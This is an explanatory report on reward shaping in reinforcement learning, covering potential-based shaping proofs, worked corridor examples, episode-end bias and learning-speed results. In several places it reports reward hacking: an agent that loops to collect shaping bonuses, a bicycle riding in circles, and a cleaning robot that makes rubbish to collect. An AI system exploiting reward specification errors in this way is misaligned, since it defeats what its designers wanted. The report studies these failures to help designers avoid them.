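# Reward shaping with dense auxiliary rewards: faster learning, specification errors and the cost of automation

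## What a reward function is and what shaping adds to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, called rewards. In reward shaping, the designer adds rewards to those the task provides, so that useful feedback arrives early and often. This frequently makes learning faster, but it can also change what the program learns to do, because training maximises the total of all the rewards, including the added ones.

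### Reinforcement learning in brief

The learner is called the agent, for instance the software that controls a robot arm, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, a description of the situation such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function, R(s, a, s′), calculates this number from the old state s, the action a and the new state s′. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as one game of chess or one attempt to pick up a cup, after which the agent starts again.

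Training aims at the largest sum of rewards over the episode, which may mean accepting a poor reward now for a better one later. This sum is the return. Usually later rewards count for less in it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return; with γ = 0.99 it adds about 0.91. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

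Many algorithms look for an optimal policy by estimating how much return each action is likely to bring. Write Q(s, a) for the estimate attached to action a in state s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, a′ is the next action, and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which combines r with the estimate for the following step. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

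An agent cannot always take the action it currently estimates to be best, since it would never find out about the alternatives. It also has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences are still uncertain. A simple way to do this is to act at random a fixed fraction of the time. A second difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions deserve the credit for a reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) illustrates this with soccer. If a player receives credit or blame only after a goal, learning is slow because one number has to cover a long run of passes, tackles and sprints.

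### A corridor with eleven cells

Both difficulties appear even in a task as small as a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts at cell 0, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal at cell 10. It can move one cell left or right, except that a left move at cell 0 leaves it where it is. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. The optimal policy is to go right ten times.

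An agent that has never reached the goal has no basis for choosing right over left. If it chooses by coin toss, it needs 110 moves on average to first reach the goal. With the goal at cell 100, the average rises to 10,100, because the time grows roughly with the square of the distance. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which an agent that receives no reward signal has nothing from which to update its policy and keeps acting at random until it receives a reward.

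Learning is still slow after the agent first reaches the goal. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the agent corrects them by the rule above. The first arrival changes only the estimate for moving right from cell 9. On the next run, the estimate for moving right from cell 8 can rise, because that move now leads to a cell with an estimate above zero. The change spreads back one cell at a time, so even if every run after the first goes straight to the goal, it doesn't reach cell 0 until the tenth run.

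Now add a second reward function, F, which pays 0.1 for every move that takes the agent one cell to the right and 0 for every other move. The agent trains on the sum of the two:

R′ = R + F

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues define reward shaping in this general form in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. In the corridor, it addresses both difficulties. The first time the agent happens to step right from cell 0, it immediately receives a reward of 0.1, and the estimate for that move rises without any visit to the goal. The agent then explores to the right more often, and each useful move has its own reward, which leaves much less credit to assign.

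The drawback is that F changes the total reward. Without discounting, a straight walk to the goal used to earn 1 and now earns 2, half of it from F. F also rewards a right move that only undoes a left one, so an agent can keep collecting it without ever reaching the goal. Whether going back and forth earns more than finishing depends on the discount factor and the size of the bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues built what amounts to a two-dimensional version of the corridor, a 20 by 20 grid with a bonus for every move right or down, and their agent fell into such a loop.

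### True reward, shaping reward and task metric

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The true reward defines the task before anyone adds guidance; in the corridor it is R. The shaping reward is the auxiliary term F. The designer judges the trained policy by the task metric, such as the share of episodes that end at the goal or the number of moves it takes to get there. Some papers call this metric fitness or a benchmark score.

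All three appear in another experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues, on a standard test problem, cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The true reward was a penalty when the pole fell and zero otherwise. The shaping reward was a small bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning. To compare the trained agents, the researchers counted the steps for which the pole stayed upright, to a maximum of 10,000. An agent that rocks the pole to and fro to collect the bonus may still do well on this count. But a policy that holds the pole perfectly still earns no bonus, so, as the researchers point out, it is not optimal for the sum of the two rewards, even though no policy can do better at the task.

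An agent often can't be trained directly on the metric because nobody can compute it step by step. A success rate over a hundred trials is known only after the last trial, whereas the learning rule requires a number after every move. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) reviews a line of work that formally separates the metric from the reward. In that work, a fitness function scores the agent's whole history of interaction, and the best reward function is defined as the one whose agents reach the highest expected fitness across the environments they may face. The best reward function need not resemble the fitness function, because it is judged by the behaviour that training on it produces.

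The distinction also helps to locate mistakes. A specification error is a difference between the behaviour a reward function favours and the behaviour its designer wants, and reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting such an error. The error can be in the shaping reward, as with the looping grid agent, or in what the designer took to be the true reward, where more careful shaping would not fix it. Devidze gives the standard example of an error in the true reward, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for each piece of rubbish it collects and so does well by making more rubbish.

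Papers define shaping differently. Ibrahim and colleagues at one point define it as a change to the reward that speeds up learning "without altering the optimal policy", and at another as supplemental rewards that make a problem easier to learn. The first definition has been proven to hold for one family of shaping rewards, but it excludes much of what practitioners call shaping. This report uses the second, broader definition. Devidze instead describes reward design, in which a teacher replaces the original reward function with a new one. This is arithmetically equivalent to adding a shaping reward, since F can always be the new function minus the old one. Writing the new function as the old one plus F keeps the original task explicit.

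### Sparse and dense

The corridor's true reward is sparse. A sparse reward is zero or some other constant almost everywhere and gives information only at rare events such as success. A dense reward gives informative feedback on most steps.

The word "informative" matters in both definitions. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a grid task with a reward of +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any other cell. The agent receives a nonzero reward on every move, but until it reaches the goal, that reward is the same whether it moves towards the goal or away from it. The reward is therefore sparse under the definitions above. The −1 penalty favours shorter routes, but it doesn't show an agent that has yet to find the goal where to look.

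A dense reward can be the true reward rather than a shaping reward. If the task is to make a legged robot run as fast as possible, the designer wants forward speed itself, so a reward proportional to that speed at each moment is both dense and true. The same formula becomes a shaping reward if the task is to fetch something from the next room, because the designer is then only guessing that moving forward will help. Shaping rewards can also be fairly sparse. For example, a single bonus for picking up the key to a locked door is a shaping reward if the designer wants the agent to get through the door.

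### From animal training to robots

The term "shaping" comes from experimental psychology, where it means reinforcing successive approximations to the response the trainer wants. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, an experimental study of the procedure, the term first appeared in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", although descriptions of the method are older. Harutyunyan and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Skinner's work of 1938. Skinner found that teaching a rat to push a lever required rewarding any movement towards the lever, because waiting for the rat to push it unprompted could take far too long. Zoos now use the procedure routinely, for example to train chimpanzees to cooperate when keepers take blood samples.

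The rat and the corridor agent have the same problem, but an animal trainer keeps raising the standard. Once the rat reliably approaches the lever, the trainer stops giving it food for approaching and requires it to touch the lever. In reinforcement learning, the designer more often writes F once and leaves it in place throughout training, so the corridor agent's thousandth step to the right earns as much reward as its first. Rewards for early approximations are harmless if someone withdraws them in time, but they become part of the task if they stay in place.

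Researchers applied the idea to robots in the 1990s. According to Lu and colleagues, Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto used shaping in 1992 to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard, and Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used it in 1994 to teach a robot a predefined animal-like behaviour. Dorigo and Colombetti later turned an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot while it carried out its task. Maja Mataric studied the reward function itself as a way to speed up learning in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 1994. *Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain*, a journal article on the same approach, reports a test on four mobile robots that were learning to forage. The approach addresses credit assignment by combining several reward functions with "progress estimators", which supply feedback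 on partial progress towards a goal. The shaping reward in the corridor is a very crude progress estimator.

### What to achieve, or how to achieve it

The field's standard textbook advises against reward shaping. It says a reward should convey to a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Designers who know something useful about how to succeed should put that knowledge elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial value estimates.

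Gupta, Pacchiano and Zhai (2022) accept in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that a reward need only specify the task, but observe that practitioners often have to write more detailed rewards that hint at how to complete it. Their conference abstract says that most practical algorithms need "copious amounts" of reward engineering on hard tasks. Devidze explains that a sparse reward, given only for success, is the easiest kind to write because the designer only has to state what counts as success, but that learning from it in a practical amount of time is often impossible.

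Devidze rates several ways of designing rewards on whether they keep the optimal policies the same, are easy for a person to understand, and speed up learning. The success-only reward keeps the optimal policies and is easy to understand, but it doesn't speed up learning. Bonuses that a designer attaches by hand to promising states are easy to understand and speed up learning, but they may change which policy is best. Shaping rewards built from a potential, a number assigned to each state, keep the optimal policies and can speed up learning a good deal, but they are less easy to understand. These ratings are one researcher's judgement of whole families of methods, and a well-chosen bonus on an easy task may do no harm.

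The trade-off in a given case is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Proofs can establish which shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged, and how much learning time a good one can save under stated assumptions. Controlled comparisons measure whether shaping saves time on real tasks with real algorithms. A case report shows that a particular failure can happen, but estimating how often requires an audit of published reward functions. Watching people write reward functions helps show where the errors come from. Robot navigation is a useful setting for examining one popular shaping term, the straight-line distance to the goal, in buildings where the straight line runs through a wall. Measured runs of automated reward search show how much it costs to automate the designer's job and how good the resulting policies are.

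## Proofs about which shaping rewards leave the task unchanged

The bonus for moving right in the corridor can lead the agent into a loop. Researchers had met such loops in practice, notably with a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to rule them out. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards every move by the change in potential:

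F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ must be the discount factor the agent learns with. Adding this F to the true reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property, called policy invariance, holds for badly chosen potentials as well as good ones, provided the designer handles the ends of episodes correctly.

### The corridor with a discount factor of 0.99

Suppose first that the agent receives a bonus of 1 for each move right and nothing for a move left. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹, or about 9.56, in bonuses and another 0.91 for the goal, for a total of about 10.5. An agent that steps right and left forever receives the bonus on every other move, so its return is 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3. By the 23rd move, it has earned more than it would have by walking to the goal.

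Now let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that Φ is −10 at cell 0, −9 at cell 1 and 0 at the goal. A step right from cell 0 earns the agent 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. The step back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90, so the agent loses most of what it has just gained. After discounting, the small surpluses from endless round trips add up to 10. The rewards for walking straight to the goal, which fall by 0.01 per step from 1.09 to 1.00, have the same discounted total.

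| Behaviour from cell 0 | True reward | Bonus of 1 per move right | Shaping from the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.91 | 9.56 | 10 |
| Step right and left forever | 0 | 50.25 | 10 |
| Push against the wall forever | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the potential, only the true reward separates the three. The walk wins by 0.91, just as it does without shaping.

The agent does gain some shaping reward from the loop here, which may seem to contradict the usual summary of the theorem. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, starts from the undiscounted case, where the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero. With discounting, the sum can be nonzero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states that no policy can raise its total by looping, correcting the common claim that loops yield no shaping reward.

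Parr also notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount factor out of F and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the corridor, this gives about 0.50 for the endless loop and 9.56 for the walk. The error happens to favour finishing here, but the proof no longer applies when the agent discounts.

### Why the terms cancel

Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping rewards along it:

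[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the next one takes the same amount away. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same manner, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term containing γᵀ shrinks towards zero. If the task ends, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is 10 in the corridor. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so its actions can't change this sum.

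Chance makes no difference to the argument. An expected return is an average over possible sequences, and shaping shifts every sequence from the same start by the same amount. The value of taking action a in state s therefore becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

and since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the best. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, develop the comparison with physics from which the word "potential" comes. The energy it takes to lift a weight depends on the heights at which the lift starts and ends, whatever the route between them.

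Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, gives a second proof that uses the Bellman equation instead of sequences. In this equation, the optimal value of an action equals its expected reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, which excludes an agent that loops forever.

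### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For any F that no potential can produce, there is an environment, with its own rules of movement and its own true reward, in which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that relies on the theorem, restates it in this form.

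Lu and colleagues build such an environment with only three states in their version of the proof. From A the agent can go to C directly or by way of B, and C ends the episode. If F does not come from a potential, then for some choice of states it gives the two routes different total rewards. Δ is the extra amount it gives for the detour. If the true reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the true task but worse by Δ/2 with F added. For instance, if F gives 1 for every move and γ = 0.99, the detour collects 1.99 and the direct route 1. The difference is 0.99, so a true reward of 0.495 for going directly is too small to outweigh it. If F gives less for the detour, Δ is negative, and the direct route is worse in the true task but better with F added.

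Other bonuses can still be harmless in some environments. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.02 for each move right leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Above about 0.0205, an agent at cell 9 gains by stepping back to collect the bonus again before finishing. But calculating that limit requires knowing the layout of the corridor, the size of the final reward and the discount factor, and a designer who knows all of these could compute the optimal policy directly.

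Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows which moves are impossible, for instance from a map of the walls, but not how likely the other moves are or what the true reward is. Potential-based shaping is still the only additive form that is always safe for this designer, as long as the possible moves allow for an agent that can choose which neighbouring state it enters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) instead considers a single given task and characterises every change to the reward that preserves its optimal policies.

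### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as a suitable set of starting estimates. The proof compares two agents that use Q-learning, a variant of the corridor example's update rule that uses the highest estimate in the next state. One agent starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping reward, but starts with the estimate Φ(s) for every action in state s.

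At the start, then, the unshaped agent's estimates are higher by Φ(s). Let both agents make the same move. The shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the unshaped agent corrects its own in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression with the terms reordered. Both estimates therefore change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s), and the argument applies again to the next move. On a first step right from cell 0, for example, the shaped agent receives a reward of 1.09. The unshaped agent receives no reward, but it moves from a cell it values at −10 to one it values at −9, and after discounting, its prediction error is also 1.09.

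The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates for each action in a state, because adding the same number to every estimate leaves the differences between them unchanged. Wiewiora calls these ways of choosing actions advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest estimate and the most common methods of mixing in random exploration.

A fixed potential is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, which experience gradually overwrites. For agents that keep their estimates in a table, Wiewiora advises designers to set the table's initial values and leave the reward unchanged. The field's standard textbook also recommends putting hints in the initial values, so for these agents its advice is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

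An agent's starting estimates can still greatly affect how long it takes to find a goal for the first time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic. A potential can produce either situation.

Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial value estimates holds unchanged for neural networks. A network has no table to fill in, and setting its starting estimates state by state is difficult, so shaping may be the practical way to give it an initial guess about the values of states.

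### Where an episode stops

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains after the cancellation whenever an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential, and the agent's actions influence which state the episode ends in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the first ending gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first ending for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), and discount factors in practice are nearly always far higher.

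Grześ's fix is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state an episode ends. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The shaping reward on the last move then removes what the agent gained as the potential rose, or restores what it lost as the potential fell.

Time limits need the same treatment. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that potential-based shaping becomes biased when practitioners impose a finite horizon to save computation. If the corridor task stops after 100 moves with the potentials unchanged, an agent that ends at cell 0 has received 6.3 from shaping and one that ends at cell 9 has received 9.6, although neither has reached the goal. How much this matters depends on the discount. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study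 of navigation with a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, bounds the leftover shaping term at γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 4% of it.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but in one that does end it runs into the same problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding c to each reward amounts to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), which, like any other potential, has to drop to zero at the end. With 0.1 added to every reward in the corridor, the walk earns about 1.9, while an endless loop earns 10. The matching potential is −10 everywhere, and to keep the optimal policy, the last move would have to earn a shaping reward of 10 instead of 0.1.

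The repair has a side effect on learning because, with a negative potential, the jump to zero at the end gives a large reward for ending the episode in any way. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* works through an example in which an agent has to cross a room with patches of deadly lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway across, a step forward gives a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava gives 0.5. Dying and reaching the goal give the same discounted shaping reward of 1 over the whole episode, so the optimal policy still avoids the lava, but an agent that has only just begun to learn encounters the immediate reward of 0.5 first.

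### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for instance because a program is estimating it from the agent's own experience. Some researchers had argued that the potential must settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not, and their demonstration includes potentials that vary at random and never settle. The condition concerns timing:

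F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. If a cell has a potential of −5 when the agent arrives and the program revises it to −4 a moment later, the agent's next move still has to subtract −5. Each state's contribution then cancels as before, and the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential that the first state had at the start.

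Changing potentials also fall outside Wiewiora's equivalence, because starting estimates cannot include later revisions. They let the designer keep influencing exploration, which a fixed potential does not. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training, using guidance from a model that interprets images.

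Replay makes the timing requirement harder to meet. Many modern algorithms store past moves and learn from each several times, and by then the potential may have changed. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored reward. If the program recomputes Φ(s′) with the new potential but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recomputes both with the current potential, the reward has a valid potential-based form at that moment. The agent then learns from a series of shaped tasks that differ slightly but have the same optimal policies, and the theorem does not establish how well a neural network learns under these changes.

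### Advice about actions

Designers often know which action is good without having a clear idea of what a state is worth. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to such advice in 2003 by giving a potential Φ(s, a) to each pair of state and action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains the correction this extension needs. The shaped values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and because the amount subtracted differs between actions, it can change which action ranks highest. Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right 4, and the designer gives left a potential of 3 and right 0. The shaped values are 2 and 4, so an agent that takes the higher one goes the wrong way. Adding the potentials back when the agent chooses an action restores 5 and 4.

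Harutyunyan and colleagues went further and tried to accept any advice, such as a bonus for every move right or down in their grid. Their method learns a potential during training whose changes imitate the advice. They argued that if this potential starts at zero, the shaped values need no correction. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this argument is wrong and that the method can steer an agent to a suboptimal policy. The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential, which moves away from zero during training. As a result, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the first action of a sequence remains optimal, but later ones may not be.

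Behboudian and colleagues derived the missing correction and found that adding it stopped good advice from speeding up learning. Their alternative biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training, rather than adding the advice to the reward. The bias then fades to zero, so bad advice delays the agent but doesn't mislead it permanently.

Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places are another kind of reward that doesn't naturally come from a potential, because they depend on where the agent has already been. Bahrpeyma reviews several ways to keep them from changing the task. Generalized Reward Matching subtracts each bonus in full, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. Action-Dependent Optimality Preserving Shaping uses the agent's own value estimates to trim the bonus, so that it never makes an action that is worse under the true reward look better. This method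 can allow bonuses that Generalized Reward Matching cannot, but its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and in practice the trimming is only as accurate as the estimates.

### Learners that stop short of the optimum

The result extends to policies that are not optimal, which matters because training on a hard task rarely finds an optimal one. Klassen points out that the identity Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) holds for the values of any policy. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is therefore equally close to optimal for the original task. For example, if a policy falls 0.3 short of the best possible return with shaping, it also falls exactly 0.3 short without it.

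Despite this invariance, shaping can change which imperfect policy a learner ends up with. In the corridor, moving right from cell 0 is worth 0.914 and moving left is worth 0.904. With the distance potential, the values become 10.914 and 10.904. The gap is the same, but it is now less than a thousandth of the values the agent has to estimate, so an approximate learner could more easily miss it. However, the shaping reward also gives immediate evidence for moving right, which the sparse reward does not. Only an experiment can settle which effect is larger for a particular network.

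Real training methods also depart from the setting of the proof. *TACO* (2026) trains AI agents to use software tools and rewards them for changes in an estimate of how well the task will turn out, which is a potential difference without discounting. But it applies this reward to whole attempts, rescales it within a group of attempts, and uses only a rough estimate of each state's value. The paper therefore cites the theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", a description that also fits much of current practice.

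A similar difficulty arises when several agents learn together. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a game, the combinations of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own. But a game can have several equilibria, some much better for the players than others. Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can change which one the agents reach, because it changes how they explore.

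### No promise of speed, and no check on the true reward

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the theorem as "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. In the corridor, if the potential falls by 1 with each cell towards the goal, the first step right gives a reward of −0.99, while pushing against the wall gives a reward of 0. After trying that step, the agent estimates a lower value for moving right than for pushing, so it keeps pushing, and only random exploratory moves can take it away from the wall. Parr argues that the damage is limited because the agent can still find the optimal policy.

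A potential that ranks the states correctly can still mislead an agent early in learning. Adding 10 to the distance potential everywhere except the goal, where it stays at zero, makes it run from 0 at cell 0 to 9 at cell 9. This changes neither the ranking of those cells nor the optimal policy. But the move into the goal now gives a true reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −9, so an agent whose estimates start at zero receives −8 the first time it succeeds. Müller and Kudenko derive such effects in general and suggest choosing the constant to suit the agent's starting estimates, although they warn that this can distort the rewards at the end of an episode. They also show that discounting can make the shaping reward negative for moves that make only a little progress. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, this happens when a move raises the potential by less than about 1.01.

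Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value of each state as the ideal potential. Every optimal action then earns a combined reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Lu and colleagues note that a designer cannot compute these values without a model of the environment and so has to approximate them. Even the exact values do not make up for bad starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko used them as the potential for an agent in a 25 by 25 grid, and it still failed to converge in 100,000 steps when its estimates started at 1 or at −1.

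The theorem also takes the true reward as given, so potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in it. In Devidze's example of the cleaning robot, a potential that rises as the robot nears a piece of rubbish may help it learn sooner how to collect rubbish, but the optimal policy still includes making more rubbish to collect, because the shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. To correct that behaviour, a designer would have to change the reward in a way that alters the optimal policy, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

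## Proofs about how much faster shaping can make learning

The invariance theorem does not cover how long learning takes. With a sparse reward, the agent spends much of that time searching randomly for its first success.

### How long a random walk takes

Write dᵢ for the average number of moves an agent that tosses a fair coin needs to get from cell i of the corridor to cell i + 1. At cell 0, half its moves take it right and half leave it in place, so d₀ = 2. At any later cell, the agent either moves right at once or falls back a cell and has to make up two:

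dᵢ = 1 + ½(dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ)

This simplifies to dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + 2. The ten stages take 2, 4, 6, … 20 moves, which add up to 110. For a goal n cells away, the total is n(n + 1).

Now suppose that every wrong move sends the agent back to cell 0. It needs ten right moves in a row, like someone waiting for ten heads in a row. Let Eₙ be the average time to reach cell n. The agent first has to reach cell n − 1, then makes one more move, and half the time has to start again:

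Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ

Therefore Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2, which gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. In general, Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2, which is 2,046 for the ten-move corridor.

The time can grow exponentially even when mistakes are less severe than this. Whitehead (1991) proved in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning with estimates starting at zero needs exponential time in an idealised class of environments if a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. Whitehead expects this to be common. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will mostly do something useless or harmful. The middle column of the table shows the corridor with a coin that comes up wrong 55% of the time.

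| Distance to goal | Wrong move costs one cell, 50% wrong | Wrong move costs one cell, 55% wrong | Wrong move leads back to start, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 254 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,788 | 2,097,150 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 28.5 billion | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

Whitehead's remedy was an outside critic that immediately rewards or punishes each move. If the agent can also undo the moves the critic punishes, the average learning time is at most proportional to the length of the solution, regardless of the environment's size. With a fair coin, this limit is three moves per step of the solution, or 30 moves for the corridor. However, the critic must know the optimal action in every state.

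### A penalty for every step

*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that an agent can avoid taking exponential time to reach the goal without such help. The agent only needs a reward of −1 for every move and estimates that all start at zero. Each move then looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent turns to moves it has tried less often. In the corridor where wrong moves lead back to the start, with no discounting and with each correction replacing the old estimate completely, the agent reaches the goal after 90 moves even if every tie is broken in favour of the wrong move. An agent that chooses by coin toss takes 2,046 moves on average.

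The penalty changes the estimates in a way that records where the agent has already been, though it still doesn't show where the goal is. High starting estimates have a similar effect. If all estimates start at 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for a move that earns nothing drops to 0.99, so the untried alternative looks better.

Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that the number of moves grows, in the worst case, with the cube of the number of states. No method that starts without knowing the layout has a slower-growing worst case over all environments, although drawing a map along the way reduces the growth from cubic to quadratic in some of them. These results assume that actions have fixed outcomes, that the agent always knows its state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes tasks with permanent mistakes, such as dropping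 a glass.

### The reward horizon

A shaping reward that contains information about the goal can reduce the search further. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) measures this by the reward horizon, the number of actions an agent must look ahead to identify the best first action from the rewards. The definition also requires the best plan to outperform the alternatives by enough, relative to the randomness in the rewards, that the agent can detect the difference in a reasonable number of trials.

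With only the goal reward, the corridor's reward horizon is 10. An agent at cell 0 that compares every plan must consider 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of moves, only one of which earns anything. With the distance potential, a step right earns 1.09 and a push against the wall earns 0.10, so the horizon is 1 and the agent has only two moves to compare.

Laud and DeJong's algorithm tries every plan of that length from the current state, repeating each one until it can pick the best with confidence. It then fixes that plan's first action and moves on. They proved that its learning time is exponential in the reward horizon and depends on the number of states that a good policy is likely to visit, not on the total number of states. The states a good policy is likely to visit may be a tiny part of the environment.

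Ordinary Q-learning does not use the reward horizon explicitly, so Laud and DeJong tested whether it also benefits from a shorter one. They took a shaping function that already worked for a simulated two-legged walker and delivered its average value after every action, every five actions or every fifteen. The walker first covered 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, and after 7,000 with no shaping. Because the shaped runs all used the same function, the differences between them come from delaying and averaging the feedback. These figures come from learning curves that each average only ten runs, on one task.

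### Planning less far ahead

A short reward horizon is of limited use if the algorithm keeps planning far ahead. Even when the potential equals the optimal value of each state, so that one step of lookahead is enough, an algorithm with γ = 0.99 goes on estimating the consequences of each action over roughly a hundred steps. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the discount factor along with the reward. They start from a guess h(s) at the optimal value of each state and choose a number λ between 0 and 1:

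r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

γ̃ = λγ

The agent trains on the reward r̃ with the discount factor γ̃. At λ = 1 this is the original task, and at λ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward and the guess about the next state. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the new discount factor is 0.891, and the weights on all future rewards add up to about 9 instead of 100. Training this way is the same as shaping with h as the potential and lowering the discount factor, apart from a potential-based term that doesn't affect the optimal policy.

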